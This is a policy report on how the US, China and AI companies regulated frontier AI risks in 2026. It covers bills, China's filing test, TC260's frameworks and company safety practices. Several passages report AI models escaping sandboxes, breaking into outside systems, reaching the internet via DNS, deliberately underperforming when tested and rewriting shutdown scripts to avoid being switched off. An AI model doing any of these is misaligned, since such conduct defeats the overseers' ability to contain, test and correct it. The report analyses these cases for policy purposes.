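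On 16 June more than 200 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the override (Axios, *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought the override would make it do more harm than good.

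Obernolte and Trahan then narrowed it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that they introduced the frontier part as a separate bill on 23 July, with four cosponsors from both parties. This version would have overridden state law only on catastrophic risk, leaving states free to regulate child safety, privacy and consumer protection. The change won the support of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, but the bill would still have displaced SB 53. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on another draft, which combined a federal power to block unsafe models with an override of state law. By December Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act again, and none of the three leading bills would override a stronger state law.

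### Three bills in early December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they require before a model is released.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
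| Stage | Revision of a July bill | Announced 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Power to block a model | Yes | Yes, since every advanced model needs approval before release | Yes, including emergency orders |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Safety standard | No binding federal standard | Approval before release | Standards set by the government |

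The FRONTIER Act is the lightest of the three. Its July text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) defines catastrophic risk using California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion, and the definition covers developing and storing a model as well as releasing it. The MONITOR Act sets up a licensing system. Hashim and colleagues describe it as making official what the Trump administration already does informally.

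Schiff's choice of outside testers is a little surprising, because in September he wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that one of the most promising ideas was to put truly independent monitors inside AI companies. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to that, since government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before it released them. That would require many more skilled testers than CAISI probably has now.

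The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position could seek damages from the developer whose model attacked it. Another provision deals with loss of control more directly than any other measure in Congress. It would let CAISI make developers set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research, in which models improve their successors without people in charge.

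The commerce secretary could issue emergency halts almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the other duties would begin only 18 months after it was signed. Even if Trump signed it on January 1, 2027, developers would not have to meet most of its requirements until July 2028.

He is unlikely to have the chance that soon. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must start again. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help, but to enact a bill they would need Trump's signature or two-thirds votes in both chambers. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him in September as still opposed to regulation, though he has since said he doesn't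 mind guardrails.

Republican support is also limited. The July FRONTIER Act had three Republican sponsors, but Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the only bipartisan bill of the three. Maloy, the SAFE AI Act's only Republican sponsor, says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, that the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own." This suggests some Republicans would accept federal rules because those rules leave state powers alone.

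### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

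Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, collects the objections:

- Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.
- To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would give no deference to the department or to the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm of blocking the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell it to weigh the harm of letting the model out.
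- The bill would override SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, and would also stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.
- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

Hashim does consider the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than those in the July FRONTIER Act. Anthropic called its proposals sensible. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the override was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it.

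Lutnick's June letter gave Anthropic a good reason to want a judge involved. He would probably have struggled to defend that decision under Anthropic's bill. But a court case could take far too long if a model really was about to cause a disaster. A better rule would let officials halt a model at once and require them to justify the order before a judge within days.

### The case against federal rules

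Critics of regulation worry first that it would slow AI development. CSIS says the federal government shares this concern about overregulation, and in March 2026 the White House told Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. The events of June weaken this argument, because Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days without any AI statute being used. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, which promotes a bill requiring a shutdown switch, says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". A statute with published standards and deadlines might disrupt companies less. This reply supports the FRONTIER Act better than the MONITOR Act, which would make every advanced model wait for approval.

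Another objection is that large companies would turn the rules to their advantage. They can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over far more revenue than small rivals can, and they have the staff to help write the legislation, as Anthropic did. Revenue thresholds address the difference in compliance costs, since the heaviest state duties start at $500 million in revenue. To limit companies' influence over the rules, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and groups including Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked in a letter to the Senate that the government, not the companies, set the standards. Anthropic's draft supports their point, because the company's influence produced a weak rule and repealing the state laws would not have made it stronger.

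The argument about China is harder to answer because American law can slow OpenAI without slowing Moonshot AI, and Chinese open-weight models are close enough behind to benefit from a long delay. Publishing a safety plan or reporting an accident barely slows a developer, so the argument has little force against SB 53. It has much more force against the SAFE draft, which would limit the growth of capabilities. If CAISI set tight limits while Beijing set none, the United States could give up its lead and still face the same dangers from Chinese models. Such limits would therefore work much better if China made a similar commitment that Washington could verify.

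### What developers must manage now

For now, SB 53 is the main law that requires American developers to manage any of the named dangers. Large developers above the compute threshold must have a plan for three of them: help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks that a model carries out largely on its own, and loss of control. This counts as a binding rule on the five-level scale, but each company decides how much risk its plan allows.

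Developers have no comparable duty to keep powerful models away from terrorists. Their frameworks must explain how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, but SB 53 does not stop a company from publishing its weights. Neither SB 53 nor RAISE deals with accidental war between countries. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. However, Congress has passed no frontier AI law that would let the SI Force punish a company that refused.

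## What has the Chinese government done about them?

Before a company can offer a public AI service such as a chatbot in China, the service must pass a check by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of such services. No American law requires a check like this. But the published test mostly covers political and discriminatory content. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, has been writing about loss of control and AI-aided biological weapons since 2024, in guidance that companies have no legal duty to follow. A national AI law that could create such a duty is still only planned.

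### How a chatbot gets onto the market

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect that August. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, and regulators read this broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots.

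Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to launch a chatbot that runs on its own model.

1. The company checks its training data. It must reject any source in which more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or harmful. Reviewers then read a random sample of at least 4,000 items, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable.
2. It writes banks of test questions, puts them to the model and scores the answers. It can do this itself or hire an outside tester.
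3. It sends the results to the provincial CAC office, together with the questions, its list of blocked keywords, the instructions it gave to its data labellers and its user agreement.
4. The provincial office reviews the file, tests the model and passes the case to the CAC in Beijing.
5. If the CAC accepts the filing, it adds the service to a public list and gives it a number, which the company must display to users.

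A company whose app only calls a model that someone else has already filed goes through a simpler registration with the provincial office.

The Chinese term for this procedure, *bei'an* (备案), means putting on record. In practice it works like a licence, because a company can't lawfully launch a covered service without it. Regulators can order a provider to correct a breach, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses. The CAC had listed 346 filed services by the end of March 2025. On the five-level scale, the filing requirement is a binding rule with plenty of evidence that it is used. Whether it addresses any of the named dangers depends on the questions in step 2.

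### What the test measures

TC260 published the test in February 2024 in a technical document called *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. It later turned the document into a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025.

The 2024 text requires a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. Two more tests measure refusals. In the first, testers draw at least 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 percent of them. In the second, they draw at least 300 from another 500 that the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5 percent. The second test includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a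 developer can't pass by making its model refuse every question on a sensitive subject.

TC260 also set a minimum number of questions for each risk:

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum questions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "core socialist values" | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as infringing copyright | 5 | 20 | 100 |
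| Harming other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccuracy or unreliability in specialised services | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 31 | | 1,130 |

The first two groups account for 850 of the 1,130 required questions, or 75 percent. They are also the only groups that the "should refuse" bank has to cover. The company chooses how to fill the rest of the 2,000.

None of the 31 risks is about a model's ability to hack, help build a biological weapon or evade its operators. The closest are in the first group, which includes promoting terrorism, endangering national security, inciting subversion and damaging the country's image. A tester could put a question about making explosives under one of these headings, but would be judging only the text of the answer. To find out whether a model can break into a network, a tester has to give it tools and a network to attack.

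The pass mark also works better for testing content than for testing dangerous abilities. A chatbot that gives a politically unacceptable answer one time in ten would embarrass officials, but one that gives a usable recipe for a pathogen that often would be catastrophic, because a terrorist can keep asking until it gives one.

In one passage of the document, TC260 does ask providers to be cautious about AI that may deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to AI's possible use for writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. The passage gives no test questions or pass mark for any of these dangers.

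In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a sandbox, an isolated test environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A question-and-answer test would not have revealed that behaviour, however many questions it contained.

The procedure also applies to services, not to models themselves, so a developer that uses a powerful model only inside the company does not have to file anything. California's SB 53, by contrast, covers internal use. The 2023 measures contain no separate test for publishing a model's weights.

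### Labels, companions and ethics committees

Since 1 September 2025, Chinese services have had to label AI-generated content. Users must see or hear a notice, depending on the medium, and the file must carry a hidden label in its metadata. Platforms must check for these labels and warn users about content that appears to be synthetic. The rules help against fraud and fake news, and could help against a forged video that starts a military panic, but they do little about the other named dangers.

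The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. Concordia AI judged the article to be mainly a policy signal. It creates no new binding obligations for AI developers and does not directly address the use of AI for cyberattacks.

Regulators have been quicker to act on AI companions. In December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for chatbots that simulate human relationships, and on 10 April 2026 it issued the final version with four other agencies, effective 15 July. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), companies may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors. The final version softened the draft's requirement that a human take over a conversation when a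 user seemed suicidal. It instead requires "necessary intervention measures" and contacting a guardian or emergency contact. According to a commentary from the University of Cologne, services must undergo a security assessment at launch, after major technical changes, and when they reach one million registered or 100,000 monthly users.

A less prominent rule from the same month may matter more for dangerous research. On 2 April the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other bodies told universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees to review AI projects before they go ahead. The draft had required a committee only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that qualification. Certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts.

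This is the Chinese rule most likely to apply to a model before anyone outside the company can use it. Its weakness is that a company can review its own projects. The company may also outsource the work to a service centre, but the same centre can't carry out both reviews of a project. Concordia AI expects the rule's effect to depend on details that standards bodies have yet to write, including how to assess risk and what skills a reviewer needs.

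The agencies' May 2026 guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, come closest to addressing loss of control, and they list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The Straits Times reports that developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and that users should keep the final say over its decisions. But under China's Administrative Penalty Law, only laws, regulations and formal ministry rules can create penalties, so the guidelines cannot impose fines of their own. The guidelines rank as a procedure on the five-level scale.

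### Three versions of the safety framework

TC260 addresses the named dangers most directly in its AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of AI risks and suggested remedies. The committee published the first version in September 2024 and has replaced it every September since. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that research institutes and companies helped draft the latest version under the CAC's guidance. That version came out on 14 September 2026, ten days before Xi met Trump at the White House.

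Loss of control has been in TC260's framework since the first version. *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists the risk of AI copying itself, becoming self-aware and "attempting to seize control from humans", which China Media Project (2024) reported within days of publication. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, discuss loss of control in version 2.0. But Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, writes that version 3.0 "explicitly adds loss of control risks".

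TC260 treated the risk of losing control of AI more seriously in 2025 than in 2024. In 2024 it listed this risk last under "ethical risks", after discrimination and changes to the social order, in a heading that placed it "in the future". In 2025 the committee added a warning about a sudden leap in AI's intelligence and made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. Sheehan and Singer point to a new appendix that would give humans the final decision at critical stages, and to a proposal for "circuit breakers and one-click control" in extreme situations. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describes this version as a move from a static list of risks to managing AI through its whole life cycle.

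TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) now treats much of the danger as current. It lists deceiving testers, hiding abilities and taking system permissions without authorisation as flaws of models themselves. A box describes reported cases in which models disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately did worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems. The last case closely resembles the July break-in at Hugging Face. In the preface, TC260 warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that its speed and direction may exceed human control. TC260 also calls for research into shared principles on "catastrophic risks".

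The treatment of biological weapons has changed less. In 2024 TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the expertise people need to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In 2025 it added that terrorists might obtain such knowledge through AI systems that retrieve outside documents. In both years it proposed, in almost the same words, leaving sensitive material out of training data. That would help, but a model that searches the internet can find some of what its developer left out. Concordia AI reported that in September 2026 the CAC again flagged risks from combining AI and biology.

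TC260 has become much more candid about open-weight models. Version 1.0 mentions only that flaws in one model can pass to others built on it. Version 2.0 warns that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but its only remedy is to assess such flaws more thoroughly, which Sheehan and Singer call "unsatisfying". Version 3.0 states the central problem, that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and its developer can't repair every copy. TC260 balances this by criticizing closed models, whose safety rules outsiders can hardly inspect.

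The government has not responded to this diagnosis by restricting open-weight releases. It introduced AI export controls in October 2026, but Concordia AI concluded that these would not end such releases. Officials also see the openness of Chinese models as a strength. Eastmoney (2026) quotes one boasting in November that a Chinese model had recently helped respond to an international security incident, apparently a reference to Hugging Face's use of the open-weight GLM-5.2.

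### From framework to standard to duty

No version of the framework is binding. On the state television programme *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law agreed that it is not mandatory, but called it a yardstick regulators can use to measure a company. Guidance can become binding in China in more than one way.

TC260 usually starts by turning a concern into a technical standard. Most Chinese national standards carry the code GB/T and are voluntary. A standard becomes compulsory if the government issues it with the code GB, or if a law or regulation requires companies to follow it. A regulator can also use a voluntary standard to decide whether to approve a service, as the CAC does in its filing test. TC260's 2024 document had no legal force of its own, but a company that ignored it had little chance of getting its chatbot online.

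Labelling went from guidance to a legal duty in less than a year, which shows how fast the process can go. In September 2024, TC260 recommended clear labels on AI output in version 1.0 of the framework. The CAC and three other agencies issued the labelling measures in March 2025, along with a compulsory standard, GB 45438-2025. Both took effect on 1 September.

The same 2024 document also named loss of control, but work on it has moved much more slowly. TC260 issued a guide to AI emergency response in September 2025, with a system for classifying and grading incidents. In spring 2026 the committee published a 90-page report on agents that describes 11 security threats and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. Concordia AI found that the report focuses on near-term problems such as data leaks, though it also includes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for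 people to intervene. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that over 350 people from more than 200 organisations met in Shanghai in May to discuss 16 proposed national standards. The work is serious, but the people doing it had not yet written a binding rule, though they could.

Labelling is also easier to check. An inspector can open a file and see whether the label is there, but nobody yet has a reliable test for whether a model will resist its operators. Testing is lacking for simpler problems too. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC centre that helped to draft version 3.0, as saying that China urgently needs routine professional testing of safety guardrails and for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components. Another official described the intended system, which would combine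 companies' own assessments, outside verification and spot checks by regulators.

Some of China's state-backed testing has narrowed. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, included tests for power-seeking and hostility to humanity in its first AI safety benchmark in April 2024. By early 2025, CAICT's published update covered only hallucination, models' tendency to make things up, according to Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI.

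Priorities may explain part of the delay. Concordia AI reported that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. The think tank also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for hacking. Its ranking of loss of control came before the break-ins of summer 2026, and version 3.0 suggests that TC260 now sees that risk as more urgent.

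### A safety institute without powers

In February 2025, around the Paris summit, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA. They presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of AI and CAICT. In Chinese it is called a research "network", which describes it better than "association" or "institute".

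CnAISDA gives foreign institutes someone to talk to, and its members can do research and advise ministries. It cannot demand access to a model, set a binding standard or stop a release. CAISI and the British institute also rely largely on companies' cooperation, but they are government bodies with their own testers, while CnAISDA depends on its members' expertise. Unlike CnAISDA, the CAC has authority over AI services offered to the public.

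Even its diplomatic role may not last. In September 2025, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the new global AI body China was setting up would replace it as the country's main vehicle for AI safety.

### The AI law that China is still planning

On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, promised faster AI legislation, along with safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Phoenix's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) reports that developers and operators would need to manage risks better and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, and that the government would ease the burden with transition periods, guidance and "regulatory sandboxes". In these sandboxes, companies can try new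 products under supervision with more room for error.

Mandatory disclosure of incidents would be a real addition if it covered cases like the Hugging Face break-in. But Wang did not publish a draft, a deadline or a list of dangers. The NDRC's spokesman, Jiang Yi, had already said on 31 July that the government would speed up work on the AI law (TMTPost, 2026). The State Council, China's cabinet, had put a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it as a named item in 2025. The day after Wang spoke, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no national law dedicated to AI.

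Legal scholars have written their own drafts of an AI law, which have no official standing. In April 2026 a team at Nanjing University became the third group to produce one, by Concordia AI's count. Its 13-page draft would leave the details to later regulations. It would ban uses of AI that harm national security or support terrorism, and put extra duties on "high-risk" activities, including those in critical infrastructure. It also treats some abilities as high-risk in themselves, including spreading content on a large scale and mobilising society, so even this draft partly reflects the CAC's concern with public opinion.

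In two state media articles that April, other Chinese writers argued that conditions for a law were "not ripe" or that a systematic AI law would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology. The NDRC's promises in July and November suggest that supporters of a law have gained influence since then, but the promises do not settle what the law would contain.

### Does China regulate AI more than the United States does?

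Chinese commentators often present their system as stricter than America's. Phoenix describes the planned life-cycle rules as among the most comprehensive in the world, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua made a similar case in answering Trump's claim that China has no guardrails. Trump was wrong. A Chinese developer needs the CAC's acceptance before launching a public chatbot, while an American one can decline the federal review of covered frontier models. China also has national rules on labels, companions and ethics committees, and Congress has passed no general equivalent.

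Sheehan and Singer argue that China wrote its binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. The filing test supports this, with hundreds of compulsory questions about political values and discrimination but none specifically about pathogens, network attacks or escape from human control. Only the framework and other guidance cover those dangers in detail. California's SB 53, by contrast, covers all three.

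So far, Beijing has mostly issued guidance on the risk of losing control of AI. The main exception is the ethics reviews, which companies must hold and which a committee could use to stop dangerous research. China's concern with information is also connected to its concern with control. Thorbecke observes that a party so intent on keeping control has little reason to let autonomous machines operate unchecked. That gives Beijing a motive to regulate loss of control.

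If Kestrel, the model that could shut down a power grid, had a Chinese developer, it could pass the published test by answering political questions correctly. The published procedure doesn't require anyone to examine the model's hacking ability. The CAC might still refuse the filing if it learned of the danger some other way, and companies have strong reasons not to defy the agency.

The CAC could change this faster than Washington could. It already controls access to the market, so TC260 could add tests for dangerous abilities to the filing standard without waiting for the AI law. Finding people to run the tests would be harder. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind America's.

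## How much of the work is left to AI companies?

American and Chinese AI companies do most of the safety work on their strongest models, much of it by choice. In 2026 developers held back a powerful model, paused training, paid outsiders to test their systems and deliberately made their models worse at hacking. No law in either country required those steps, and in most cases no official could order a company to continue them.

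### What American companies chose to do

Before California's SB 53 took effect, developers had begun writing the kind of safety framework it requires. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with such a framework by November 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

The plans varied in quality. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that Meta's threshold for acting on a danger was too high and that Meta had not made clear who would decide. xAI set numerical limits but did not explain what it would do if a model exceeded them. The reviewers also judged outside assessments of frontier models "far from independent".

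Anthropic went beyond a written plan in April 2026, when it gave up sales by withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public. In its June review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Anthropic therefore had a good reason for caution, even if its announcement made the model sound more revolutionary than it was.

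The restriction also delayed general access to this class of model by only two months. Anthropic then put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Other developers did not have to delay their releases. DeepSeek released V4 for anyone to download on 24 April, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

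OpenAI has twice paused some of its own research. On 18 August, weeks after its models had broken into Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for success. Axios reported the pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. The company paused again on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access from a supposedly closed environment. OpenAI's incident report, *An agent used DNS to reach an external chatbot*, traces the access to DNS, the system that computers use to look up internet addresses. Engineers can easily overlook DNS when they seal off a test environment.

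The second pause covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models and ended on 1 October. In its November document *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company described what it had changed:

- Frontier training runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models keep testing the barriers for weaknesses.
- A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.
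- Staff must prepare safety cases, which are arguments backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use.
- A model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before its public release.

The last change applies to internal use, which the federal review under Executive Order 14409 may never cover. A safety case also puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, who can't simply point out that nobody has found a problem. But no law gives an outsider a say in whether OpenAI's case is good enough.

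### Staff and executives ask for a slower pace

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research on their successors. They addressed the government because no single employer could provide what they wanted, since a company that slows down alone mostly loses its lead to a rival.

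Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he would slow his company's development too. Altman wrote, according to ABC News, "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." Amodei was less sure that companies could ignore the competition, and warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk".

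In November, Amodei asked Congress in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to require developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators into their offices, and to allow the government to block risky training. He also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause. According to Axios' December report *AI leaders beg*, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself.

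Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

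Anthropic's reply is right, and it shows a limit of the company's April decision to withhold Mythos Preview. Withholding a model protects the public from people who would misuse it, but it gives much less protection against a model that breaks out of a test environment, because the company is still running it.

### Safety reports for 857 Chinese models

Chinese companies had published very little about their own safety tests. SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The nine were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (also known as Z.AI), MiniMax and StepFun. For each model, the researchers looked for a published safety result that they could match to it.

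China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that researchers found a safety test result for 31 Chinese model releases, or 3.6 percent. Only nine releases, or 1.1 percent, had a result available at or before launch, when it could still help someone decide whether to use the model. The researchers found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 releases. The other 13 presumably had some disclosure but no result for the particular model.

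The count measures publication, so it would miss a company that tested its models but kept the results private. Chow's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek ran such tests without announcing them. Still, customers, researchers and foreign governments cannot examine private tests. The count also gives a minor model from 2021 the same weight as a flagship from 2026, which probably makes current practice on the strongest models look worse than it is.

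A possible reason for the silence is that nobody important was asking. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at Shanghai's main AI conference in July. It reports that Chinese developers generally treated safety as compliance with government rules, and that loss of control was rarely among their priorities. Those rules, including the CAC's filing test, gave developers little reason to check whether their models would escape.

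### The change of autumn 2026

Within weeks of the SemiAnalysis cut-off date, several of the same companies were doing more. Zhipu had acted slightly earlier. Thorbecke writes that it carried out security reviews and then released the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages. A staged release gives a company time to find faults while it can still correct them.

On 24 October, Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). Moonshot already trailed its American rivals in this skill. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the earlier Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on hacking in a joint American and British test in July, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. The reduction also makes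 the new model less useful to people who defend networks, because they use many of the same skills.

Tencent published the most. Its 81-page system card for Hy4, which describes the model's abilities, risks and safety tests, includes outside evaluations of frontier risks. Thorbecke calls Tencent the first major Chinese AI company to publish such evaluations. Two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, tested the model before release. Chang (2026) reports in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* that Tencent also limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data.

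The timing was less impressive, because the first users had Hy4 before they had its system card. When Tencent (2026) launched the model on 4 November, it promised the weights and the card "in the coming days". The company had also open-sourced a preview version on 28 August.

Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship model and kept the more powerful version closed, which looks like caution. Heads of Chinese AI companies told Graylin and colleagues that the more closed approach was a business decision.

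The trend continued into December, when DeepSeek published a risk management policy with stricter conditions for releasing its most advanced models. MiniMax found that its new M4 could chain software flaws to escape a sandbox and attack the company's infrastructure. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that MiniMax strengthened its defences and removed some abilities from the public version. It will offer those abilities to a few Chinese research institutions, much as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Ma writes for Global Times, a state newspaper that tends to present Chinese companies as responsible, but MiniMax had little to gain by inventing the security problem.

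### The outside test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The most detailed public evidence on a Chinese model is the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. Concordia designed and ran the tests, agreed on its fee in advance, and did not let DeepSeek review or veto the findings.

Concordia AI tested V4 Pro for hacking, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, with and without guardrails, which are extra safeguards added around a model. V4 Pro could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help people troubleshoot laboratory work that can serve both medicine and weapons. Overall, its dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best closed and open-weight models.

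The results on control were worse. Without guardrails, V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 percent of the relevant cases to avoid being switched off. Guardrails reduced this to 12 percent, which is still high. Concordia AI advises caution about these figures because the model often recognised that it was in a test. It might behave differently in a real shutdown.

V4 Pro's safeguards were also weak against determined attackers. When testers adapted their attacks to the model's defences, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points on a 100-point scale. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that the research group FAR.AI had already found the safeguards brittle.

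The assessment has limits that good contract terms could not remove. Concordia AI used the model through its online interface and could not examine its inner workings. The version it assessed dates from August, and it published its findings in late November, too late to affect that release.

### How Concordia AI scores models

Concordia AI also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which compares many developers' models over time. It covers hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. In each area, some tests measure how much dangerous work a model can do, and others measure how reliably it refuses harmful requests or behaves safely. Concordia AI combines both kinds of results into a Risk Index, so a very capable model with strong safeguards can score better than a weaker model with almost none.

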